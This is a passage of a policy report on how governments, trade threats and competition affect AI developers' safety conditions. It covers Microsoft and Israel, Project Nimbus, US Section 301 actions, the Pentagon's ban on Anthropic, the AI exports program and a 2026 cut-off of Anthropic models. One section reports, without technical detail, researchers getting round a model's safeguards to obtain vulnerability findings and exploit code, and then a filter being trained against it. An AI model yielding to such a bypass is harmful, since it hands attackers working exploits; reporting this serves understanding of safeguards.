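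Other pressures pushed Microsoft towards enforcement. Employees and investors had objected to its military work, and protesters had gathered at its American headquarters and at a European data centre. Enforcement put a sale in Israel at risk, but failing to act risked legal trouble in Europe, a far larger market, because the recordings were in the Netherlands.

Microsoft has since tightened its checks on national-security customers before they sign and created an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some foreign markets. Globes reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026, and managers in France took over temporarily. When a seller relies on local staff to supervise a sensitive customer,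 those staff may not tell headquarters everything they know.

### Project Nimbus

Lawfare describes Microsoft's decision as evidence that companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches" against state surveillance. A government can try to forbid such switches in its contracts, as Israel had done in 2021 when it awarded Google and Amazon Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion.

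The contract's terms are secret, but *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), an article sharply critical of Google and Amazon, reports that leaked documents describe clauses meant to stop the companies from withdrawing services even if Israel's use breaks their ordinary terms of service. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israeli officials had wanted this protection in case employees or shareholders pressed the companies to pull out. Google and Amazon also agreed to build data centres inside Israel, which puts the data further from foreign regulators' reach than Microsoft's Dutch servers did.

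People familiar with the talks told The Guardian that Microsoft's bid for Nimbus had suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If they are right, this is unusually direct evidence of export pressure, since a foreign buyer asked sellers to give up control and the contract went to two companies that accepted its terms. But the sources are anonymous, and it is unclear which demands Microsoft refused or how much its refusal mattered compared with price and technology.

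Amazon was already hosting Israeli military data on Palestinians when Microsoft cut off Unit 8200. In early 2024 an Israeli military department called Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to analyse them with Rekognition, the company's facial recognition service. The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев* cites sources who told The Guardian that soldiers used the images to identify people at temporary checkpoints in Gaza. Amazon replied that it cannot see what customers store in its cloud. But leaked documents indicate that the department told Amazon about the upload in advance, so Amazon may have known the essentials without looking at any files.

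Amazon has been stricter with police. In 2020, after US protests over racism in policing, it banned police forces from using Rekognition to match faces, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. The ban doesn't cover armies, so Amazon did not have to waive it for Israel, whose army was able to use facial recognition on people in an occupied territory while the police ban was in force.

Soon after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, an employee in Google's cloud division passed on requests from Israel's defence ministry for more access to Vertex, Google's platform for building AI applications. The employee warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*, which summarises internal Google documents obtained by The Washington Post. In a document from November 2023, the employee thanks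 a colleague for helping with the request.

This is close to a direct record of the pressure in the two-seller example, since a salesperson argued that refusing would only help a named competitor. It doesn't show that Google dropped a safety condition in response. Wider access to a platform is an ordinary customer request, and the summary has no information on how the ministry used it.

A former Google employee has made a more specific accusation in a complaint to the US securities regulator. The complaint alleges that in July 2024 someone using an Israeli military email address asked for help making Google's Gemini model better at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial footage. It also alleges that Google staff suggested improvements and ran tests, according to Kıbrıs Manşet's report *Eski çalışanı, Google'ı İsrailli bir şirkete destek vererek yapay zeka ilkelerinin ihlaliyle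 suçladı*.

Google replied that it had given a standard answer to a general question and no further technical help, and that the account spent very little on AI services. At the time, Google still had its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it dropped seven months later. If the complaint is accurate, support staff were already working around the pledge, whereas Google's account would show only that they check little when a military customer asks for help.

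### Allied defence and security agencies

American developers do not appear to have published any 2026 contract with an allied defence ministry that sets out what the ministry may not do. More is known about the limits in their contracts with the US military, partly because of Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three uses that the company's Pentagon contract rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It names the countries in OpenAI's cyber-defence programme but gives no contract terms for them.

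OpenAI's national security principles, published in July 2026, are the best available guide to what it asks of these governments, and they apply to both existing and new partnerships. They allow intelligence work and offensive military operations, but OpenAI will not support systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation, or uses that facilitate war crimes. The principles permit tools that help with targeting, subject to closer review.

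The ban on mass surveillance covers only a government's surveillance of its own population and of other people within its jurisdiction. An agency that recorded every phone call in a neighbouring country would not clearly break it, whereas Microsoft's rule protects civilians anywhere. How the ban applies to Unit 8200 might depend on whether Gaza and the West Bank count as under Israeli jurisdiction. OpenAI's February policy forbids mass surveillance without limiting the ban to domestic cases, so a foreign agency could reasonably ask which version applies.

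The principles also allow partnerships with countries like the UAE. OpenAI writes that some important American allies may not "fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that it will weigh their strategic value alongside their laws, oversight and respect for rights. If a partner's conduct shows "sustained or systemic misalignment" with the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

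OpenAI accepts that it may see little of how its systems are used in highly sensitive settings. It relies mainly on the customer's own oversight officials, with audit logs or automated misuse detection where the risk justifies them. This could work in a country with independent inspectors and a parliament that questions the government, but it offers much less protection where the officials who check the system answer to the people using it. In those countries, the seller would probably learn of misuse only through a leak, as Microsoft did.

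## Trade threats and government penalties aimed at safety conditions

Since 2025 the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that regulate American technology companies, and its Defense Department has excluded Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of Claude.

Trade threats against other governments affect developers indirectly. A law in a large export market can require a developer to do what it had only promised, as the EU's AI Act has begun to do with safety frameworks. If trade threats persuade a country to drop such a law, keeping that promise becomes voluntary again.

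### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government penalise foreign practices even if they break no trade agreement. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) only has to find that a practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens American business. Section 301 may require weaker proof of injury than other US trade laws, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*. ITIF, a Washington think tank, favours using the procedure against EU competition rules if talks fail.

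A company can petition USTR to open a case, or USTR can open one itself. A committee of officials from several departments reviews the complaint, holds hearings and recommends a response. USTR must then publish its proposed penalties for comment before it decides. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) notes that the law sets a 12-month deadline, but USTR can move faster. It opened cases about excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies on March 11, 2026, and announced findings against 14 of them on November 25. Hearings on the proposed tariffs start in late January, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

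The penalties can include tariffs on goods and fees or restrictions on services, and they can fall on industries outside the dispute. 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, quotes a trade specialist, Yan Guangpu, who warns that a dispute over technology rules could hurt European exporters with little connection to technology. Those exporters would have a reason to lobby against a law that doesn't otherwise concern them.

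Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law.

### The threats since August 2025

In August 2025 Trump threatened more tariffs on countries with "digital taxes, legislation or regulations", according to *The New Containment Doctrine* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. That month the EU signed a framework agreement with the United States and promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The European Commission did not accept that this promise covered its main technology laws. Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal* reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in 2025 that three of them were not part of the trade talks: the AI Act; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online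 platforms; and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal and harmful content.

On December 16, 2025, USTR threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU kept restricting American service companies, and said it would take a similar approach to countries that copied the EU. According to CEPA, another Washington think tank, USTR contrasted the EU's restrictions with a list of large European service companies with wide access to the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral. Penalties on Mistral would have punished it for laws it did not write and left American developers with one less foreign rival at home.

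A day earlier, the US government had paused a technology deal with the UK, citing a lack of progress on trade barriers, including digital taxes. British officials played down the pause as a negotiating tactic.

The threats grew larger in 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne over France's 3% tax on the revenue of big digital companies. He also threatened the same tariff on imports from EU countries planning similar taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

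In July, US lawmakers asked for a Section 301 case against the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). On July 23, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, partly for favouring its own services in search results. Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU the next day (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

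Four months later, USTR still did not appear to have opened the case. On November 28, a column on the conservative American website Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), urged the administration to begin it formally.

In October, Washington also repeated a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quotes. In the manufacturing case, USTR has proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, or 20% if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. If USTR counts the EU's promise about digital barriers among those commitments, it could penalise the EU for the DMA without opening a separate case.

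The EU has some leverage too. It approved its side of the tariff deal in June, as EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reports, but it can suspend the deal if the United States has not carried out its own side by the end of 2026. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* describes the truce as fragile. The two sides are still talking, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined EU trade ministers by video on November 30, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

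### How much of this concerns AI safety

Very little of this pressure has been about AI safety. The US government's specific threats have mostly concerned taxes and competition law, and its action against the AI Act has been much milder.

| Type of rule | Main US action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | Threats of 100% tariffs; Section 301 investigations | Six smaller economies have agreed not to impose discriminatory ones; France had kept its tax as of July |
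| EU competition law (DMA) | Steel tariffs tied to softer enforcement; Section 301 case announced | Law still in force, with a new fine for Google in July |
| EU content law (DSA) | Request to join X's court case against a €120 million fine | Law still in force |
| EU AI Act | Listed as a trade barrier | Some duties delayed, others in force |

The AI Act appears in the National Trade Estimate, an annual list of foreign trade barriers that USTR (2026) sent to the president and Congress on March 31. The Act had been listed before, according to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026). St. Louis, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen and strongly opposes the list, counts AI policies from five other jurisdictions on it. Most of the objections to those policies concern support for local industry, such as Japan's subsidies for its own AI developers. The list also includes digital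 competition rules in nine jurisdictions and digital taxes in eight.

Being on the list carries no penalty, but it isn't harmless, since Trump held up a copy of the 2025 edition when he announced his worldwide tariffs. Groups outside government also try to influence what goes on it. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, asked USTR to include the AI Act and other European laws.

Even when American officials criticize European rules while discussing AI, they may mean competition law. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that removing the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would fix "90 percent of issues" holding back American and European leadership in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe* (2026). The DMA limits how companies such as Google and Meta combine users' data from different services, which could restrict the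 data they have for training models. This objection is commercial, and removing the DMA would leave every safety duty in the AI Act in place.

### Where the pressure changed rules

American pressure has worked best on smaller economies. CSIS found that Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia had signed trade agreements with nearly identical clauses. Each country promises not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, or other measures that discriminate against American digital services. In exchange, they get lower tariffs on products such as food and consumer goods. None of the agreements had come into force when CSIS wrote.

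These countries mostly gave up rules they might have made later. CSIS doesn't name any existing law that they repealed, so the cases are better evidence that tariffs can prevent new rules than that they can reverse existing ones.

The clauses don't mention AI safety, but they may be broad enough to cover it. A safety law that applied only to the most capable AI models would affect few companies, several of them American. Washington objects to the DMA on similar grounds, because five of the seven companies it covers are American. If Indonesia copied the EU's duties for advanced models, the United States could argue that the law discriminated in practice. Malaysia would have a better defence, because only its agreement recognises a right to regulate in the public interest.

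Larger economies have resisted. In September 2025, Brazil's government sent its Congress a bill modelled partly on the DMA, and it did not withdraw the bill when USTR investigated the country's trade practices, including digital trade. Brazil later voted to fast-track the bill, according to ITIF. By November 2026, the United States had a Section 301 action in place against Brazil and was proposing to add tariffs on some sugar and aircraft. South Korea tried to avoid a confrontation by writing a narrower bill about how platforms treat merchants, but the United States objected to that too.

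The EU has kept all of its main technology laws but has moved a little on procedure. Brussels had insisted that the DMA was not up for negotiation, yet Greer said in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing it "really for the first time ever". The fine on Google three months later suggests that these talks had not stopped enforcement, though nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the fine would have been larger without them.

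CSIS explains the pattern by market size and domestic politics. A small country gains more from lower tariffs than from regulating its tiny digital market, whereas voters in Brazil or Europe may support the rules. American pressure is therefore least effective in the markets whose laws AI developers find hardest to ignore. It may mainly stop those laws from spreading to countries with too little market power to impose safety conditions of their own.

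### The delay to the EU AI Act

In July 2026, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's main safety duties. The European Parliament had adopted the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June, and it entered into force on July 27, three days after Trump announced his investigation. Because Parliament acted before the announcement, the announcement cannot explain the law, and any American influence must have come from the earlier threats.

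The amendment delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It delays the rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys until August 2028.

The EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers. The Commission gained the power to fine their makers on August 2, as planned, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment also made parts of the law stricter. It banned AI systems designed to create realistic intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to investigate companies and fine them for each day a breach continues, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

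That combination is hard to explain as giving in to the United States. A government that wanted to satisfy Washington would have started with the DMA or the duties that fall most heavily on American developers. The delay instead helps a wide range of companies, many of them European, that make or use AI for hiring, lending or medical equipment.

Europe also had practical reasons for the amendment. Its preamble cites the late arrival of technical standards, which companies need to show compliance, and delays in setting up national regulators. Supporters spoke of reducing bureaucracy and protecting European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

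American threats may even have made it harder to loosen the rules. CEPA reports that Commission and national officials said privately that open attacks from Washington were more likely to hinder than help their efforts to reduce regulation, because European leaders did not want to appear to give in. Officials would probably say this even if the threats had worked, so their account isn't conclusive, but it fits what the EU changed.

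The delay was therefore probably Europe's own choice, with American pressure a minor influence at most. Commercial competition still mattered, because European politicians worry that their companies are falling behind American and Chinese ones, which gives them a reason to loosen rules even without foreign pressure. Until the end of 2027, a developer that restricts the use of its models in hiring or lending will have less legal support for that condition in Europe.

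### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow the department to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to "all lawful use" without these limits, and Anthropic refused, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

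On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts.

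| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce that they will exclude Anthropic |
| March 3 | Hegseth issues a formal finding of supply-chain risk |
| June | A government directive targets suppliers that limit government use |
| August 27 | A federal court in California overturns one of the two designations |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |

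The courts reached different results mainly because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The judge found that a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith did not fit that description. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic met this definition when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks.

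The appeals court's majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling covers the Defense Department and its contractors, and does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

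This reasoning could affect every developer that sells to the department. Elsewhere, training a model to refuse is among the best ways to enforce a safety condition, because it works even where the seller cannot monitor the customer. Under this ruling, doing so can make the seller count as a security risk. Developers may therefore find it safer to write a limit only into the contract, where the customer can ignore it much more easily.

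The June directive extended the dispute beyond Anthropic. Other suppliers could have attributed Anthropic's exclusion to a personal quarrel, but the directive exposes any supplier that restricts government use to penalties.

OpenAI's experience complicates this account, because OpenAI says its Pentagon contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If the department accepted nearly the same limits from OpenAI, it cannot have objected only to the limits. The details may differ, such as who decides whether an operation counts as surveillance. A seller that leaves that decision to the department has given up much more than one that keeps it, even if both publish the same list of forbidden uses. The department may also have wanted to punish Anthropic for arguing in public. According to ETV Bharat, the California ruling found that the Pentagon had illegally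 punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI.

### Who should decide which uses are allowed

The government argues that elected authorities, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how the military uses its tools, within laws that Congress writes and courts enforce. It also fears that Anthropic could change the model in a later update, and that officers might discover during an operation that the software refuses a task they are legally allowed to perform. The appeals court thought this fear was reasonable.

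The argument applies most strongly to conditions that would let a company overrule an individual military decision, and less strongly to limits that both sides knew about before the department started using the model. If a company declines to sell its product for some purpose, the government can still pursue that purpose with its own tools or another supplier's. "Lawful" is also a loose limit when technology changes faster than the law. Many surveillance laws were written when reading everyone's messages would have taken an impossible number of people, and AI removes that obstacle without any change in the law.

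The department could have settled the disagreement in the ordinary way, by refusing to buy from Anthropic, but it went further and barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The contract was worth less than a third of one percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing business with defence contractors could cost the company more, and the label may also worry customers with no ties to the military.

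Critics of this approach can reply that undercutting one seller weakens every seller's conditions. Suppose three developers all refuse to support mass surveillance. The government then has to accept the limit, use a worse model or build its own. Once one developer agrees, the replacement argument applies to the other two. A penalty adds to the pressure on them to agree and shows them what to expect if they refuse. But this reply assumes that the sellers' limits are good. Someone who thinks private companies should not restrain an elected government will see the same result as a success.

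### What the dispute means for foreign buyers

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a government contract to keep a safety condition, although the pressure did not come from an export market. Anthropic kept its two limits through an ultimatum, a ban and six months of litigation. A foreign ministry with a contract of similar size would usually have less power over an American company than the Pentagon does, so a developer that can refuse the Pentagon should also be able to refuse the ministry.

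That inference has limits, because Anthropic's rule on surveillance protected Americans, and breaking it would have outraged many of its employees and customers at home. A foreign government that wants to watch its own citizens would instead be subject to Anthropic's general usage policy. The company can adjust that policy in government contracts, and fewer people in the United States would notice if it did.

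No allied government appears to have publicly asked an American developer for "all lawful use". The closest known equivalent is Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon, which predates the Pentagon's demand.

Other governments could now copy the phrase "all lawful use", which would mean something different in each country. In the United States, the constitution, Congress and the courts would still limit use, but almost nothing would in a country whose ruler can legalise surveillance by decree. A developer that accepts the phrase from Washington but refuses it from another government would have to explain why that country's laws are not good enough. OpenAI's national security principles allow it to judge partners on such grounds, but any company with money at stake would find it awkward to tell an ally that its laws are inadequate.

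### What companies changed in response

Concessions are much harder to see than threats, which are usually public because they have to reach the people they are meant to influence. No developer appears to have said that it loosened a safety condition because of a tariff threat or what happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI published its national security principles, which permit offensive military operations, the month after the directive. It may have written them to reassure the US government or to explain work it was already doing for the military and for foreign partners, and the timing doesn't show which.

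The public also knows far more about Anthropic's refusal than about any agreement, because Anthropic sued and the courts had to publish their reasons. A company that accepted the department's terms would have had no reason to sue, and could have dropped its old conditions without leaving a public record.

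## US export promotion and the June 2026 cut-off of foreign access

The US government also influences which American AI systems foreigners can buy. Since 2025 it has been setting up a programme to promote AI exports, but for nearly three weeks in June 2026 it kept foreign customers from using Anthropic's newest models. Both powers matter for safety because the government can impose the same safety condition on every American seller, so that none loses customers to another by meeting it.

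### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which is meant to get other countries to build on American AI instead of Chinese AI. Companies form consortia that each offer a "full-stack" package, covering everything from chips to finished applications. American officials then present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu", according to the US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page.

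Each package must cover five layers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out who may supply them.

| Layer | What it includes | Main limit on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks, cloud services | Normally at least 51% American content by value |
| Data | Systems for preparing and labelling data | No Chinese-controlled consortium members |
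| Models | AI models and systems | Normally majority American-owned; no Chinese open-weight models |
| Security | Protection of the models and systems | No Chinese-controlled consortium members |
| Applications | Software for a particular job, such as health care or defence | No Chinese-controlled consortium members |

A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in its own country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of Mistral supplying the models in a package for France.

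The programme started late. The US Department of Commerce was supposed to invite proposals by October 21, 2025, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Instead, it asked for public comments that month (US Department of Commerce, 2025) and did not open the call for proposals until April 1, 2026. It had received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline. Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but GPPi notes that former Commerce officials had expected far more.

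A consortium with an approved package may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences, and referrals to federal agencies that offer loans, guarantees and political risk insurance. Commerce guarantees none of this in any particular case. IFP calculates that the two agencies most likely to provide financing have about $305 billion for all their projects over six years. That is less than half of the $650 billion that IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone.

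Faster licences are probably worth more to a company such as Microsoft, which could not put advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against a programme that only approves deals companies would make anyway. If the programme works that way, Commerce will have little leverage over the terms of those deals, because a company that disliked the terms could sell without official help.

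### What Commerce requires of buyers

Commerce approves any package it judges to be in the national interest. It considers, without a scoring formula, whether the package meets the programme's rules, advances the aims of Trump's order, and follows American or comparable cybersecurity standards, and how well it handles national security risks.

The national security assessment covers who will use the technology and for what purpose. Applicants must describe how they comply with export controls and identify any customers or uses that might be subject to them. The assessment could stop a sale that would help the Chinese military, but the criteria don't require applicants to have a usage policy, monitor customers for misuse or keep filters switched on, and they give no explicit credit for doing so.

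The cybersecurity layer does not fill this gap, because it protects a model and its data from attackers but does not protect other people from the customer. A ministry could buy a package with excellent cybersecurity and use it to monitor journalists. Commerce has the discretion to reject such a sale, but a seller cannot know in advance whether it would.

Commerce also says that a proposal will generally be stronger if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. This makes sense as trade policy, but it directs the programme's help towards the sales where American sellers are likely to face the most pressure to relax their conditions, because a buyer who already has a Chinese offer can most easily refuse those conditions.

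IFP had proposed minimum security measures, including customer identity checks, for packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of computing power. For countries that are not close allies, it preferred cloud services run by American companies, which can check customers and revoke access. Its main concerns were military use and the diversion of chips to China, though the same checks could help a seller enforce its usage policy. In the call for proposals, Commerce asked applicants to describe their own security measures and did not adopt IFP's minimum.

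### The first approved packages

The Commerce Department approved 33 consortia on November 16, 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Nineteen companies lead the consortia, and several lead more than one. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

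Salesforce, which sells business software, offers a package that runs on its own cloud and uses AI models from both Salesforce and other companies. Those companies will depend partly on Salesforce to notice when a foreign customer breaks their conditions, just as Anthropic depends on the cloud companies that resell Claude.

Approval brings government support but no contract, and it is too early to judge whether it leads to sales. The Commerce Department scheduled a second round to open on November 30 for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. These companies need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, which should make it easier for a developer to get help selling a model without the other layers.

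### How the cut-off unfolded

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and was intended for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreigners from using either model without a licence. The ban applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to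 its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. About 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day.

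Mythos had never been on general sale, and lifting the controls did not change that. News reports that "both models" came back are therefore correct about the law but can mislead readers about access.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Anthropic's customers generally | A small group of approved partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
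| June 26–30 | No customers | About 100 American organisations |
| From July 1 | Anthropic's customers generally | Approved American organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it tested the same tasks on eight less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is correct, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

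To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing.

The cut-off therefore made a safeguard stricter for customers everywhere, although the pressure came from the seller's own government rather than its export markets. The extra interruptions still gave customers reason to complain, and in September Anthropic announced that its new models would interrupt some cybersecurity work much less often.

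### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The department relied on a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown explains in an article on Mondaq that this was new in several ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Although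 the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country, including close allies.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal argument weak for a related reason. Fable's users get answers but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible, but export rules already don't count it as an export when a company in the United States gives foreigners a finished program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the underlying code.

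An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In July the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Foreign buyers still have no published test for when Commerce might cut off access again. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule written under President Biden would have controlled the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally removed it in November. The rule that replaced it concerns chips and computing power. Commerce could still send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, though a court might stop it.

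### Whether foreign customers switched

If the cut-off drove many customers to Chinese suppliers, use of Chinese models should have risen faster after June 12. The best public figures come from the routing service OpenRouter, which counts tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for usage.

| Date | Chinese models on OpenRouter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2026 | 61% of tokens | Gülen |
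| Mid-April 2026 | More than half of tokens at the largest developers | Codesota |
| Week of the June 12 order | The four most-used models | Fortune |
| Mid-2026 | Roughly 61% of tokens | National Law Review |

Chinese models had overtaken American ones well before the order. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reports almost the same share for February as National Law Review does for the middle of the year. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) shows Chinese developers of open-weight models growing from almost nothing to more than half of the use it tracked over the twelve months to April. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, dates most of the growth from March onward, which is hard to reconcile with Gülen's February figure but is still months before Anthropic received the letter.

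These snapshots are too far apart to rule out a small jump in June. In the week ending June 15, total OpenRouter use rose about 6%, from 44.6 trillion to 47.1 trillion tokens, according to Digital Today. But only the last few days of that week came after the order, and the total includes American models.

Other changes in the same weeks make it hard to isolate the order's effect. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and some customers would have tried a cheap, capable new model whatever happened to Fable. Digital Today also links the popularity of Chinese models to American companies' move away from flat-rate pricing. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

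OpenRouter's figures don't describe the whole market either. Its users are developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily, so they are unusually likely to leave a supplier. The figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and companies that buy models from the developer or from a large cloud provider such as Microsoft.

Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, according to SBS Star's *“Don’t Sell!” As U.S. Blocks Claude, Chinese AI Sweeps the Market*. Codesota estimates that tokens from premium developers cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If Chinese models handled 61% of tokens and American models the rest, Chinese developers would earn about 14% of the revenue if American tokens cost ten times as much, and about 5% if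 they cost thirty times as much.

Download figures suggest that Chinese models are widely used, but they don't show how much the order contributed. By July, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Qwen. Much of this happened before June, and people may not have kept using the models they downloaded.

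Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable returned, was about twelve times as high as a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster without the cut-off, so the figure is only a rough guide to its effect, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

### How buyers reacted

Political leaders reacted more strongly than the market did. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that economies that build on American AI are in danger if Washington can "turn off the switch" overnight, and said it would hurt the American companies too. Neil Shah, an industry analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the ban was "a great move for China".

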